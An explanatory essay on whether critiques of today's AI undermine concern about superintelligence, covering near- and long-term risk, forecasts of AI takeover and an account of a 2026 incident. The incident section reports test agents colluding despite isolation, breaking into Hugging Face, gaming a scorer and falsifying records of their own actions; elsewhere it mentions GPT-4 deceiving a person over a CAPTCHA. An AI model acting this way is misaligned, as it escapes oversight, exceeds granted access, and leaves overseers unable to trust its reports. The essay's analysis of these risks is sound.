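# Do Critiques of Today's AI Discredit Long-Term Concern about Superintelligence?

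## What is the worry about criticising today's AI?

Many writers describe what today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems get wrong. Some writers warn that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, could escape human control or cause an irreversible catastrophe. Because today's systems fail at simple things, some readers conclude that there is little to fear from future ones. A researcher who publishes an accurate account of AI's weaknesses might therefore reduce public concern about superintelligence without meaning to. People disagree about whether this happens and whether it would matter if it did.

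Richard Ngo's blog post *Deep learning - deeper flaws?* (March 2018) is one example of the kind of text at issue. It summarised four critiques of deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on large numbers of examples. The critiques came from Judea Pearl (on causation), Gary Marcus (on ten shortcomings), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (on recombining familiar words into new commands) and Alex Irpan (on learning by trial and error). Ngo took the risk from advanced AI seriously. Ten months later, Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) set out six arguments for making AI safety a priority, though it did not endorse them all. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ngo also worked as a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, on the safety team for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans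 across most intellectual tasks.

A reader already inclined to think superintelligence is a fantasy could easily finish the 2018 post believing that experts have shown it to be out of reach. Its title refers to flaws, Marcus, in Ngo's summary, thinks the whole field may be about to hit a wall, and Ngo thinks several of the objections are "quite a long way from being overcome". But Ngo did not believe superintelligence was out of reach. Ngo expected the next breakthroughs to come from some variety of neural network, and wrote near the end that superhuman performance on a wide range of tasks "is a matter of when, not if". Those are only two sentences in a post that consists mostly of objections, however, and neither concerns danger. The post mentions AI safety only once, in a passage on how hard it is to specify what a learning system should be rewarded for, where Ngo notes that systems already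 find ways to collect the reward without doing the task. People who worry about superintelligence see that problem as a reason to fear it, although the post lists it among the reasons to doubt deep learning.

The reader in this story is imaginary, and the list of limits dates from 2018, so it doesn't describe AI in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task that leading models can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. In METR's original results, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded for METR that abilities relevant to AI research are still improving fast and getting harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*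 (2026) estimates that AI agents at the company completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

AI still has weaknesses, and people still write about them. The same OpenAI figures range from 79% success at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful (also reported by Newsroom America). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real workplaces than METR's benchmark and the forecasts based on it suggest. Naam disputes the prediction that superintelligence is imminent, but a hasty reader could take this as an argument that it will never arrive, a mistake the imaginary reader of 2018 might also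 have made.

### Terms and parties

Present methods are the techniques behind the leading AI systems at the time a text appears. In 2018 these were deep learning methods. In 2026 they are large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text and are then trained further by reinforcement learning, a process of trial, error and reward. A limitations critique is a text that gives evidence or arguments that present methods fail at something, whatever its author thinks about future AI. Ngo's and Naam's posts are both limitations critiques, though they appeared eight years apart and discuss quite different systems.

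Long-term concern is concern that superintelligent AI could escape human control or cause irreversible catastrophe. The name is historical and no longer implies a timescale of decades, though many people with this concern still think in decades. In November 2026 METR reported, after eleven weeks with internal research data from the AI company Anthropic, that new models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. The forecaster Eli Lifland responded that he feared humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to the Swedish news site Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* (2026).

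Dismissal is the position that risk from superintelligence deserves no present attention. Whether someone dismisses the risk does not depend only on how likely they think it is. A person who thinks the risk is small but worth the time of a few researchers does not dismiss it. Someone can also believe the risk is real and still dismiss it, because they think it is centuries away and nothing useful can be done until then.

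Some critics of present methods do dismiss the long-term risk. Persuasion's *The misguided panic about superintelligence* calls the runaway-AI scenario "a persistent trope of science fiction", but accepts that advanced AI needs some kind of regulation. Cal Newport rejects the prospect of superintelligence in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, but still wants intervention because the companies chasing it run reckless experiments.

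Other critics share the concern, at least in part. Marcus told an audience in December 2025 that LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI and not AGI itself, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He also said that "we need a much stronger solution to the alignment problem", the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Steven Byrnes, in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), is both more sceptical of LLMs and more worried about AI. Byrnes doubts that LLMs will ever transform the world and expects that some other kind of AI will, with humanity "extremely not ready" for it. In a June 2026 update, Byrnes compared LLMs to chess engines, which get better every year but are not going to take over the world.

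Other people focus mainly on warning about existential risk from AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recalls a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause giant AI experiments, and a one-sentence statement from the same year, signed by hundreds of prominent people, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Zvi Mowshowitz gives a more recent warning in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz takes METR's findings at Anthropic as a sign that AI may be less than a year from fully driving its own improvement, and expects that such a fast transition would probably kill everyone.

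### The argument

Set out in steps, the worry about limitations critiques goes like this:

1. The critique is accurate: present methods do fail at what its author describes.
2. Many readers take it as evidence about superintelligence.
3. That inference is weak.
4. Belief in the long-term risk, trust in the people who warn of it, or attention to it therefore falls without good reason.
5. Preparation for superintelligence suffers.

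Conclusion: the author has a reason to care how readers take the text.

Premise 1 is less safe than it looks, because a critique usually contains both a measurement and a diagnosis, and the diagnosis can be wrong even when the measurement is right. For example, Lake and Baroni measured that the networks they tested failed on certain new commands. The claim that neural networks cannot learn systematic rules is a diagnosis of that failure. Later results are a better test of a diagnosis than argument is, so premise 1 should be judged by how well published lists of AI's weaknesses have held up.

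Premise 2 concerns readers, who often take from a text something its author was not talking about. MIT Technology Review's *The case against deep learning hype* (2018) reported Marcus's stated fear that overselling deep learning would bring on another "AI winter", a collapse of interest in the field, and noted that Marcus did not reject the method. The worry is that readers take such a warning about hype as reassurance about superintelligence, and Byrnes is sure that something like this happens. Byrnes answers "No no no, a million times no" to the question of whether a plateau in LLMs would prove the worry about AI catastrophe wrong, and calls the misconception rampant. One of the examples is Sarah Constantin's essay "Why I am not an AI doomer", which Byrnes thinks needed a different title. Constantin accepts that AGI is possible and that by default it kills everyone, and disputes only that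 it will come soon and through bigger LLMs.

Two published surveys also document this inference. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorted objections to AI risk into six groups. The objections about priorities include the claim that no obvious path leads from current AI to AGI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a later and longer survey, traced the same reasoning through a range of published sources. The surveys show that people make the inference but not how many do, and both come from people who warn about AI and treat most of the objections as mistakes from the outset. Real episodes, such as the reaction to OpenAI's GPT-5 model in 2025, are better evidence of whether people have used such criticisms to dismiss the long-term risk.

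Anyone who dismisses the risk will reject premise 3. If a limit of present methods is strong evidence that superintelligence will never arrive, or won't be dangerous if it does, then readers who become less worried are reasoning well and the author has nothing to regret. Byrnes defends the premise by separating timing from danger. He treats doubt about LLMs as some reason to think world-changing AI is not imminent, but hardly any reason to think it will go well when it comes. Whether he is right to separate them depends on how concern about present AI differs from concern about superintelligence, and on whether a limit of present methods is evidence against the long-term risk at all.

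Premise 4 combines three things that a critique can discredit separately. The claim that superintelligence could escape control may come to seem less likely. The people who make the claim may lose credibility, whether or not the claim does. And the subject may become a lower priority, with less money, research time and political attention going to it than before. Yampolskiy collected a long list of epithets from the debate, including "fearmongers" and "AI weenies", and most of these attack people rather than the argument. Someone who objects that superintelligence is too far off can accept both the claim and the good sense of those who make it, but the objection can still take the subject off the agenda.

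Discredit is deserved only to the extent that the evidence warrants it. A reader who should lower their confidence slightly but lowers it a lot has given up some of that confidence without good reason. Suppose a forecaster promised AGI within two years from larger versions of an existing method. A sound critique of that method should somewhat lower a reader's trust in the forecaster and push back the date by which the reader expects AGI. It should do much less to weaken the claim that AGI built another way would be hard to control. One rough check is to ask whether the critique would be just as likely to appear in a world where dangerous superintelligence eventually arrives as in one where it never does. If so, its appearance is poor evidence that the danger is unreal.

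People who warn of the risk can also lose credibility for reasons unrelated to critiques of present methods. Ngo observed in a 2019 post that it is a warning sign of motivated thinking when a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change. Ngo considered this weak evidence, because before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people might have feared deliberate use, accidental use, a chain reaction far larger than expected, or political instability, and a movement with such varied reasons would still have been right to worry. Experiments and forecasting studies can help measure how much a critique changes readers' views, and whether it changes their view of the claim, the people or the agenda.

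Yampolskiy supports premise 5 by arguing that misplaced skepticism about AI would keep resources from safety work, just as denial of climate change led to dangerous delays by governments. He adds that work should not wait even if superintelligence is far off, since safety methods might take longer to develop than superintelligence itself. Neither argument includes a measurement of lost preparation, and some people doubt that early preparation is worth much. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who likened proposing specific safety mechanisms for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. A critique could even persuade people to prepare, if it shows present systems misbehaving in ways their makers cannot fix. Premise 5 therefore also depends on whether accurate criticism of present AI can help the long-term case.

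The five premises leave open what a writer with an accurate critique should do, because a writer can have a reason to care how readers take a text and stronger reasons to publish it unchanged. Caution can also do harm. In Tech Policy Press' *The AI safety debate needs AI skeptics*, an artist who works with AI glitches describes policy conversations in which people who raise doubts about AI's powers first apologise for sounding like skeptics. The artist thinks this ritual earns them credibility with the group and makes it harder to challenge ungrounded claims about the future. Advice that made critics more apologetic would make this problem worse.

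## How do concern about present AI and concern about superintelligence differ?

Byrnes's view that a plateau in LLMs would be no comfort about AI catastrophe makes sense only if the catastrophe would have a different cause from the failures people see in LLMs now. Near-term concern is about harms, such as errors, bias, fraud and misplaced trust, from systems that exist now or soon will. Typically, people trust an unreliable system, as when someone follows a chatbot's confident but wrong medical advice. Long-term concern is about nearly the reverse, a system so capable that nobody can stop it from doing something its makers never wanted.

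A critique documenting that AI systems invent medical facts is direct evidence for near-term concern, because this unreliability causes the harm. It bears on long-term concern only if it also helps predict what later systems will be able to do.

People easily confuse the two, partly because both involve AI not doing what people want. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which surveys the risks of general-purpose AI, puts both under malfunctions. The reliability failures it describes include fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice, and no combination of current methods eliminates them, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report lists loss of control separately. ASIS, an association of security professionals, summarises it as a hypothesised case in which an AI system operates beyond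 anyone's control and regaining control could be expensive or even impossible.

| | Near-term concern | Long-term concern |
|---|---|---|
| Timescale | Now and the next few years | Decades for some people, under three years for others |
| Cause of harm | People trust unreliable systems, or criminals misuse them | A system pursues unintended goals and is too capable to stop |
| Severity and reversibility | From a wrong answer to deaths; society can usually withdraw or repair the system | Up to extinction or permanent loss of human control |
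| Kind of evidence | Complaints, lawsuits, audits, error rates | Arguments, forecasts, tests and incidents involving weaker systems |
| Remedy | Testing, liability, limits on what systems may do | Alignment research, containment, slower development |

Severity distinguishes the two concerns less clearly than it seems to. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight US states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. Deaths can't be reversed, but a court can punish the company, and the company can change or withdraw the product to protect others. People concerned about superintelligence fear losing the ability to make such corrections.

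The evidence also differs. People can count bad answers and lawsuits, but there have been no takeovers by superintelligence to count, and if the first one were permanent, nobody would get to learn from it. Before a first takeover, there would be no past cases whether or not the danger was real, though their absence makes long-term concern easy to dismiss as speculation.

In a 2014 warning that Brookings quotes, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while its long-term impact depends on whether anyone can control it. This distinction covers fraud and surveillance well, but it leaves out harm that nobody intended, such as incorrect medical advice.

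### Marcus on mediocre AI

In March 2023, Marcus found people confusing the two concerns. He had amplified the worries of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and signed the open letter calling for a pause. A colleague asked whether the letter would create unjustified fears of imminent superintelligence, and others speculated that Marcus had changed his mind.

Marcus replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his beliefs had not changed. He still thought LLMs had little to do with AGI, and he did not see rapid self-improvement by machines as an immediate possibility. In the near term he worried about "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable but very widely used systems that have wide access to the world. One of his examples was Adept.AI, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software tool.

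Marcus argued that the harm an AI can do often depends less on its intelligence than on its power, which in practice tends to mean what it has access to. Ordinary people have caused plenty of disasters, and a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. A language model connected to enough systems, or in the hands of a criminal, could do serious harm without being especially clever. Marcus pointed to a test in which GPT-4 tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. He also cited a report by Europol, the European police agency, on how language models could help with phishing, impersonation and terrorist propaganda. In the worst case, he thought, terrorism of this kind could lead to nuclear war or the deliberate release of a pathogen. He said the chance of this was above zero, but that nobody knew how high it was.

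Marcus is right that serious harm doesn't require superintelligence. But his argument works best for systems that get their access from people, because people can also refuse it. The idiot is dangerous because someone handed over the codes. People with long-term concern fear a system that could use its intelligence to get the codes itself, by breaking into computers or persuading someone. The CAPTCHA case is a small example, in which the model got help by posing as a person with a vision impairment, according to Brookings.

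Marcus connected the two concerns, writing that "the real issue is control". Hinton feared losing control of machines that improve themselves, and Marcus thought people already had too little control over current AI systems, especially once they connected those systems to outside software. He therefore called LLMs a dress rehearsal for future systems that might be harder to control, a phrase he was still using in December 2025. The comparison doesn't depend on LLMs developing into superintelligence. If companies cannot control a mediocre system, that is some reason to doubt that they could control a much better one, however it was built.

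Dan Brickley, a researcher at Google, wanted Marcus to rank AI against other dangers. Marcus thought this was a red herring, since sepsis kills fewer people than cancer and is still worth working on. That is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore one of the risks, but it is less help to a funder who has to divide a fixed budget. Researchers have run experiments on whether concern about one kind of risk crowds out concern about the other. Marcus wrote in *AI risks, short-term and long* in May 2023 that he and Hinton still disagreed about the technical details but agreed that both short-term and long-term risks were serious.

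### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

The two names suggest that the concerns differ in their dates. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers were using them for four different distinctions:

- **Capabilities:** whether a problem comes from current AI or from much more advanced AI.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future.
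- **Certainty:** whether people understand the problem fairly well or can only speculate about it.
- **Extremity:** whether to study harms of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

All four are matters of degree, and they can vary independently. For example, current algorithms could entrench inequality for generations or permanently change what people expect of privacy. These would be long-term impacts of present capabilities, which researchers may neglect if they sort concerns into only two categories. Marcus's mediocre AI is also hard to place. It is a present capability whose effects would come soon, but those effects differ in certainty and severity. Police were already writing about fraud committed with language models, while a nuclear war that began with machine-written propaganda would be both speculative and extreme.

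Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of two people arguing past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the most prominent proponent of the view that it was a threat, had never assumed it was imminent. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that time. Etzioni's evidence was relevant to that question, since work on a distant danger can often wait. But evidence about when superhuman AI will arrive does not show that it will be harmless when it does. Readers make the same mistake when they take an account of today's AI's weaknesses as proof that superhuman AI would be safe.

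Other objections are about how uncertain the long-term risk is. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars: nobody had set foot there, so he didn't see how anyone could work on the problem productively. This objection is weaker now that researchers have AI systems that misbehave in ways they can study. But progress in AI doesn't answer people who think that those alive today, or the worst off among them, should be helped first, because that disagreement is about values.

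By the late 2010s, these differences had divided people into camps. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them presentists and futurists and proposed reconciling them through their shared interest in AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that it is a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Research directions, policies and collaborations that begin with today's problems could significantly affect what happens later, and people who work on today's problems could benefit from the forecasting and contingency planning of those who look further ahead. A rule requiring companies to report serious AI incidents would be useful to both camps.

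*Bridging the gap* borrows an idea from law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. But a policy that is strong enough for chatbots that give bad advice might be far too weak for a system that resists its operators, and people who have never compared their reasons may not notice until they need a stronger one.

### The timescales have converged

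Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023) described his timelines for advanced AI as "relatively modest", with a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Christiano, who had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually, was warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 figures are about when AI would become very capable and the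 2026 figures are about disaster. But if the disaster requires very capable AI, he must now expect such AI much sooner than he did in 2023.

At a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thought some of that risk fell within the next six to twelve months. He said the odds of a takeover would be about even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped for much better odds than that, but considered the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

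He was open about how little evidence supports such numbers. There is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to draw on, so any figure is a subjective opinion. It is also unclear how far his opinion moved between September and November, because a 15% chance of catastrophe is already a high risk by most standards. But Infobae reports that over those two months, his estimate of the chance that AI progress would accelerate in a sustained way rose from 50% to about two-thirds, though he had little confidence in the data.

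Many people, including Naam, still expect slower progress, but some of the older reasons for thinking there is time to spare no longer hold. In July 2025, Brookings advised policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent risks and wrote that there was "plenty of time" to solve alignment. One reason it gave was that "not a shred of evidence" showed AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. OpenAI's figures on research tasks have since made that claim out of date. Some people with long-term concerns therefore expect the catastrophe they fear to come before society deals with biased algorithms, which are usually classed as a near-term problem.

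The takeover Christiano fears is still different in kind from a biased algorithm. He means that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Donald Trump could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. By contrast, the owner of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice can turn it off, however many people rely on it.

### The Hugging Face incident

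In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

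The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and some of its tasks were impossible. The agents spent much of their joint effort looking for a general way to fool the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Many worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards and, because they had so much material, left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

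This case makes it hard to sort AI systems into the incompetent and the dangerous. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make, and that none of their work raised their scores. They had misread the test and broken into another company because of this mistake. A critic could fairly count this as an AI blunder, but it should not reassure anyone.

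Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, see ordinary negligence in OpenAI's conduct. They count 64 days between the first sign of trouble and the end of it. In late May an OpenAI team noticed an agent posting messages and reaching the internet without permission, but shut nothing down. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test could continue. In early July OpenAI found that an intruder had administrator access to an internal system, made partial repairs and resumed testing. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable, and they warn that investigators who ask why the model misbehaved could end up building the company's defence for it.

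Several others take this view. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. Khlaaf adds that talk of autonomous machines suits OpenAI because it makes the products look powerful and the company blameless. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects that words such as "thinking" and "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience and distract from human failures. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismissed "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

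OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", evidence that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls and do dangerous things that no human directed. The company has an obvious interest in that account, but some people outside it agree. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank in Washington, describes the attack as "a shift from theory to reality" and says that AI's abilities are advancing faster than people's ability to control them. Christiano thinks the agents followed almost the same course that an attempted takeover would, but that they lacked the ambition to take over completely and didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome.

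The two readings depend on each other more than their supporters admit. Negligence means failing to guard against a danger that one should have foreseen, so Bonta has to show that OpenAI's models were dangerous. The Associated Press reports that the complaint alleges the models fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors, which is very close to what people with long-term concern have been saying. Those people, in turn, don't need to assume that companies will be careful. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Christiano's fear that laboratories' governance is probably too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong. Nine weeks of missed warnings illustrate this well. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* made the similar point soon after the attack that laboratories can be responsible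 for what their models do without fully controlling them.

The readings do conflict on whether ordinary care would have been enough. In this case it probably would have been, since OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards, let several alerts pass, and was able to shut the models down once it decided to. Nguyen and colleagues are right about that much, but the same care might not contain a much more capable system. The incident is strong evidence that present agents will break rules to get a better score, but weak evidence that they were hard to stop. A break-in from a properly isolated test, despite staff responding to the first alert, would be far better evidence of a control problem that good management can't fix.

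The attack also challenges Marcus's 2023 argument, because these agents gained access that OpenAI had tried to deny them. In his first response, *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, written before the August investigations, Marcus took some comfort that the system was cheating on a test and had not set a goal for itself. This is less comforting given OpenAI's later account, in which some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. Even without knowing this, Marcus called the attack a wake-up call and wanted the industry to slow down or pause until its safety work caught up. He thought it would do so only if the law held companies liable for the harm they cause.

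*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), by the technology-policy think tank FAI, compares the attack to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that got loose in 1988 and infected about a tenth of the machines on the internet. That accident led to the first computer emergency response team and then to years of slow institution-building. FAI recommends a similar response for AI agents, and warns that banning whole categories of experiment could stifle progress without making anyone safer.

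Liability, better isolation and emergency response teams make sense whether the problem is careless management or uncontrollable AI. Slowing development is harder to justify if negligence is the only problem, since a careless company could correct its practices and keep developing at the same speed. The case for slowing down is much stronger if more capable systems will be harder to contain even for a company that does everything right.

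## Does a limit of present methods count against the long-term risk?

If future AI will be harder to contain than the agents that broke into Hugging Face, that is a reason to slow down. This reason applies only if such AI will be built, and the limits of present methods may seem to show that it won't be. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) reasoned this way about deep learning in *AI Dangers*. They pointed out that almost all its successes depended on large sets of labelled training examples and came in narrow tasks such as recognising images. They also noted that none of the algorithms improved themselves in the way theories of runaway AI require. They concluded that the chance of superintelligence was "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", and urged governments to deal with job losses instead.

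People now reason the same way about LLMs. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a popular objection to worrying about AI. The argument is that LLMs can never be AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm (a family of methods with a different basic design) and is therefore too far off to matter. Alexander thinks this argument fails even if LLMs can never be AGI. He has a stake in the question because he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent.

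Spelled out, the inference has four premises:

- (a) Present methods cannot do X.
- (b) Dangerous AI needs X.
- (c) No method that can do X will come soon.
- (d) A distant risk needs no work now.

Conclusion: the risk from superintelligence deserves no present attention.

X is whatever the critic found missing, and "dangerous AI" here means AI capable enough to escape human control. A limitations critique usually supplies only premise (a), and the reader fills in the other three, often without noticing. But the argument needs all four. If the premises are independent, someone who is 80% sure of each should be only 41% sure that they are all true.

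### Premises (a) and (b): the missing ability

The best case for premise (a) is a limit that comes from a method's design rather than its current size. The lack of continual learning is a good candidate. An LLM's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and companies normally freeze these before releasing a model. A person gets better at a job over a year, but the frozen model's weights don't change. Readers debated this in the Astral Codex Ten comments on Alexander's essay, and one repeated Byrnes's argument that adding more reinforcement learning afterwards can't turn a system trained to imitate text into a true continual learner. If that is right, making LLMs larger won't fix the problem.

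Another reader replied that models do learn throughout training, and that companies choose to stop them. A company that releases a new model every couple of months has little reason to let the old one keep learning. On this view, models don't learn after release more because of economics than because of any technical barrier, and companies would pursue that ability if their current approach stopped working.

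A failed test cannot show which reader is right, because both expect today's models to fail. Premise (a) needs an explanation of why more data, more computing power and different training would not help, and such explanations are hard to get right. Dubhashi and Lappin were correct that deep learning in 2017 relied on labelled examples, but LLMs also use deep learning, and they learn mostly from unlabelled text.

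Premise (b) deserves more scrutiny than it gets. A critic usually picks X because it is interesting or easy to measure, not because an AI would need it to escape control. Still, some abilities look necessary. One commenter imagined an AI that could automate 90% of intellectual work but needed human supervision whenever it had to learn something new. Such a system might transform the economy, but the commenter thought it could not improve itself or take over the world.

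A different commenter asked why an AI that fell short on only 1% of tasks, or 0.1%, should be unable to improve itself. The answer depends on which tasks it fails. An inability to write a convincing sequel to *The Lord of the Rings*, another example from the thread, offers little reassurance, but people have a better chance of stopping an AI that cannot notice after three weeks that its plan has stopped working.

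An AI does not have to beat humans at everything to pose a long-term risk. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. This has not helped them much, since they survive only because humans allow it. Russell was answering Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. The same reply works equally well against a critic who finds one dimension on which AI is still behind.

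An AI might also have some of X, but less than a person has. One reader thought this would be of little use, because a system that learned 100 times more slowly than a human would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person picks up in five or ten. But Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* that DeepMind's AlphaZero reached world-champion level at chess within a day, even though it needed vastly more practice games than any human. It could do this because a simulated game costs almost nothing. Inefficient learning is a much more serious handicap where practice is slow or mistakes are expensive, so premise (b) is stronger in those cases.

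### Premise (c): how long until the next method?

AI researchers have often thought they were close to machine intelligence. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, hoped that ten men could make significant progress towards it in two months. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) to warn that what looks like one remaining step may turn out to be many. For example, there may be no single algorithm that lets a machine learn quickly from a few examples in every setting. This is the best support for premise (c): nobody can name the method that will supply X, and the search for it could take generations.

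Alexander tries to estimate how long the missing advance might take. He lists the discoveries that led to today's LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design behind LLMs in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. He then asks which is the most recent discovery that AGI will share with LLMs. Even the best-known sceptics point to a fairly recent one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not LLMs, and Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. So the missing advance might be about as big as the transformer, which was nine years old when Alexander wrote, or as big as deep learning, which was sixteen.

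To turn these ages into forecasts, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. He gives only the results, but the derivation is short. Suppose that T years have passed since the last advance and that the next will come after a further W years. The whole gap is then T + W years, and the fraction of it that has already passed is T/(T + W). If nothing is special about the present moment, this fraction is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait W is longer than t years exactly when the fraction is smaller than T/(T + t), and for a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of that is simply:

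P(the wait is longer than t years) = T/(T + t)

Setting this to one half gives t = T, so the median wait is as long as the time already past. Setting it to three quarters gives t = T/3, so there is a 25% chance that the advance comes within a third of that time. For an advance as big as the transformer, T is 9, so the median wait is nine years and the 25th percentile is three. For one as big as deep learning, the figures are sixteen years and a little over five. Alexander points out that people who expect LLMs to become AGI already think it will take about three to five years.

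Alexander anticipates two objections. The first is that researchers may have already made the easy discoveries, so the next one will take longer. He answers that fields also gain researchers over time, that the two effects usually cancel out, and that AI has been gaining researchers at an unprecedented rate. The second is that a new method might need years of development, since five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. He thinks companies spent most of those years building up computing power, which they now have. He adds that they have little reason to gamble on new methods while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stop improving, he expects the companies to try the many proposals they already have until one works.

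The rule has serious weaknesses. Its answers vary greatly depending on which milestone one counts from. It gives a 25% chance of the next advance within eight months if one starts from the reasoning models of 2024, but within about twenty years if one starts from the perceptron of 1967. Alexander chose these two because they are where the sceptics think the field went wrong, but he drew up the list of milestones himself, looking back from a success. In 1980, the rule would have given a median wait of thirteen more years, whereas the wait on Alexander's list was thirty. The rule gave a 30% chance of a wait longer than that, so this miss doesn't refute it, but anyone who had planned around the median would have been badly wrong.

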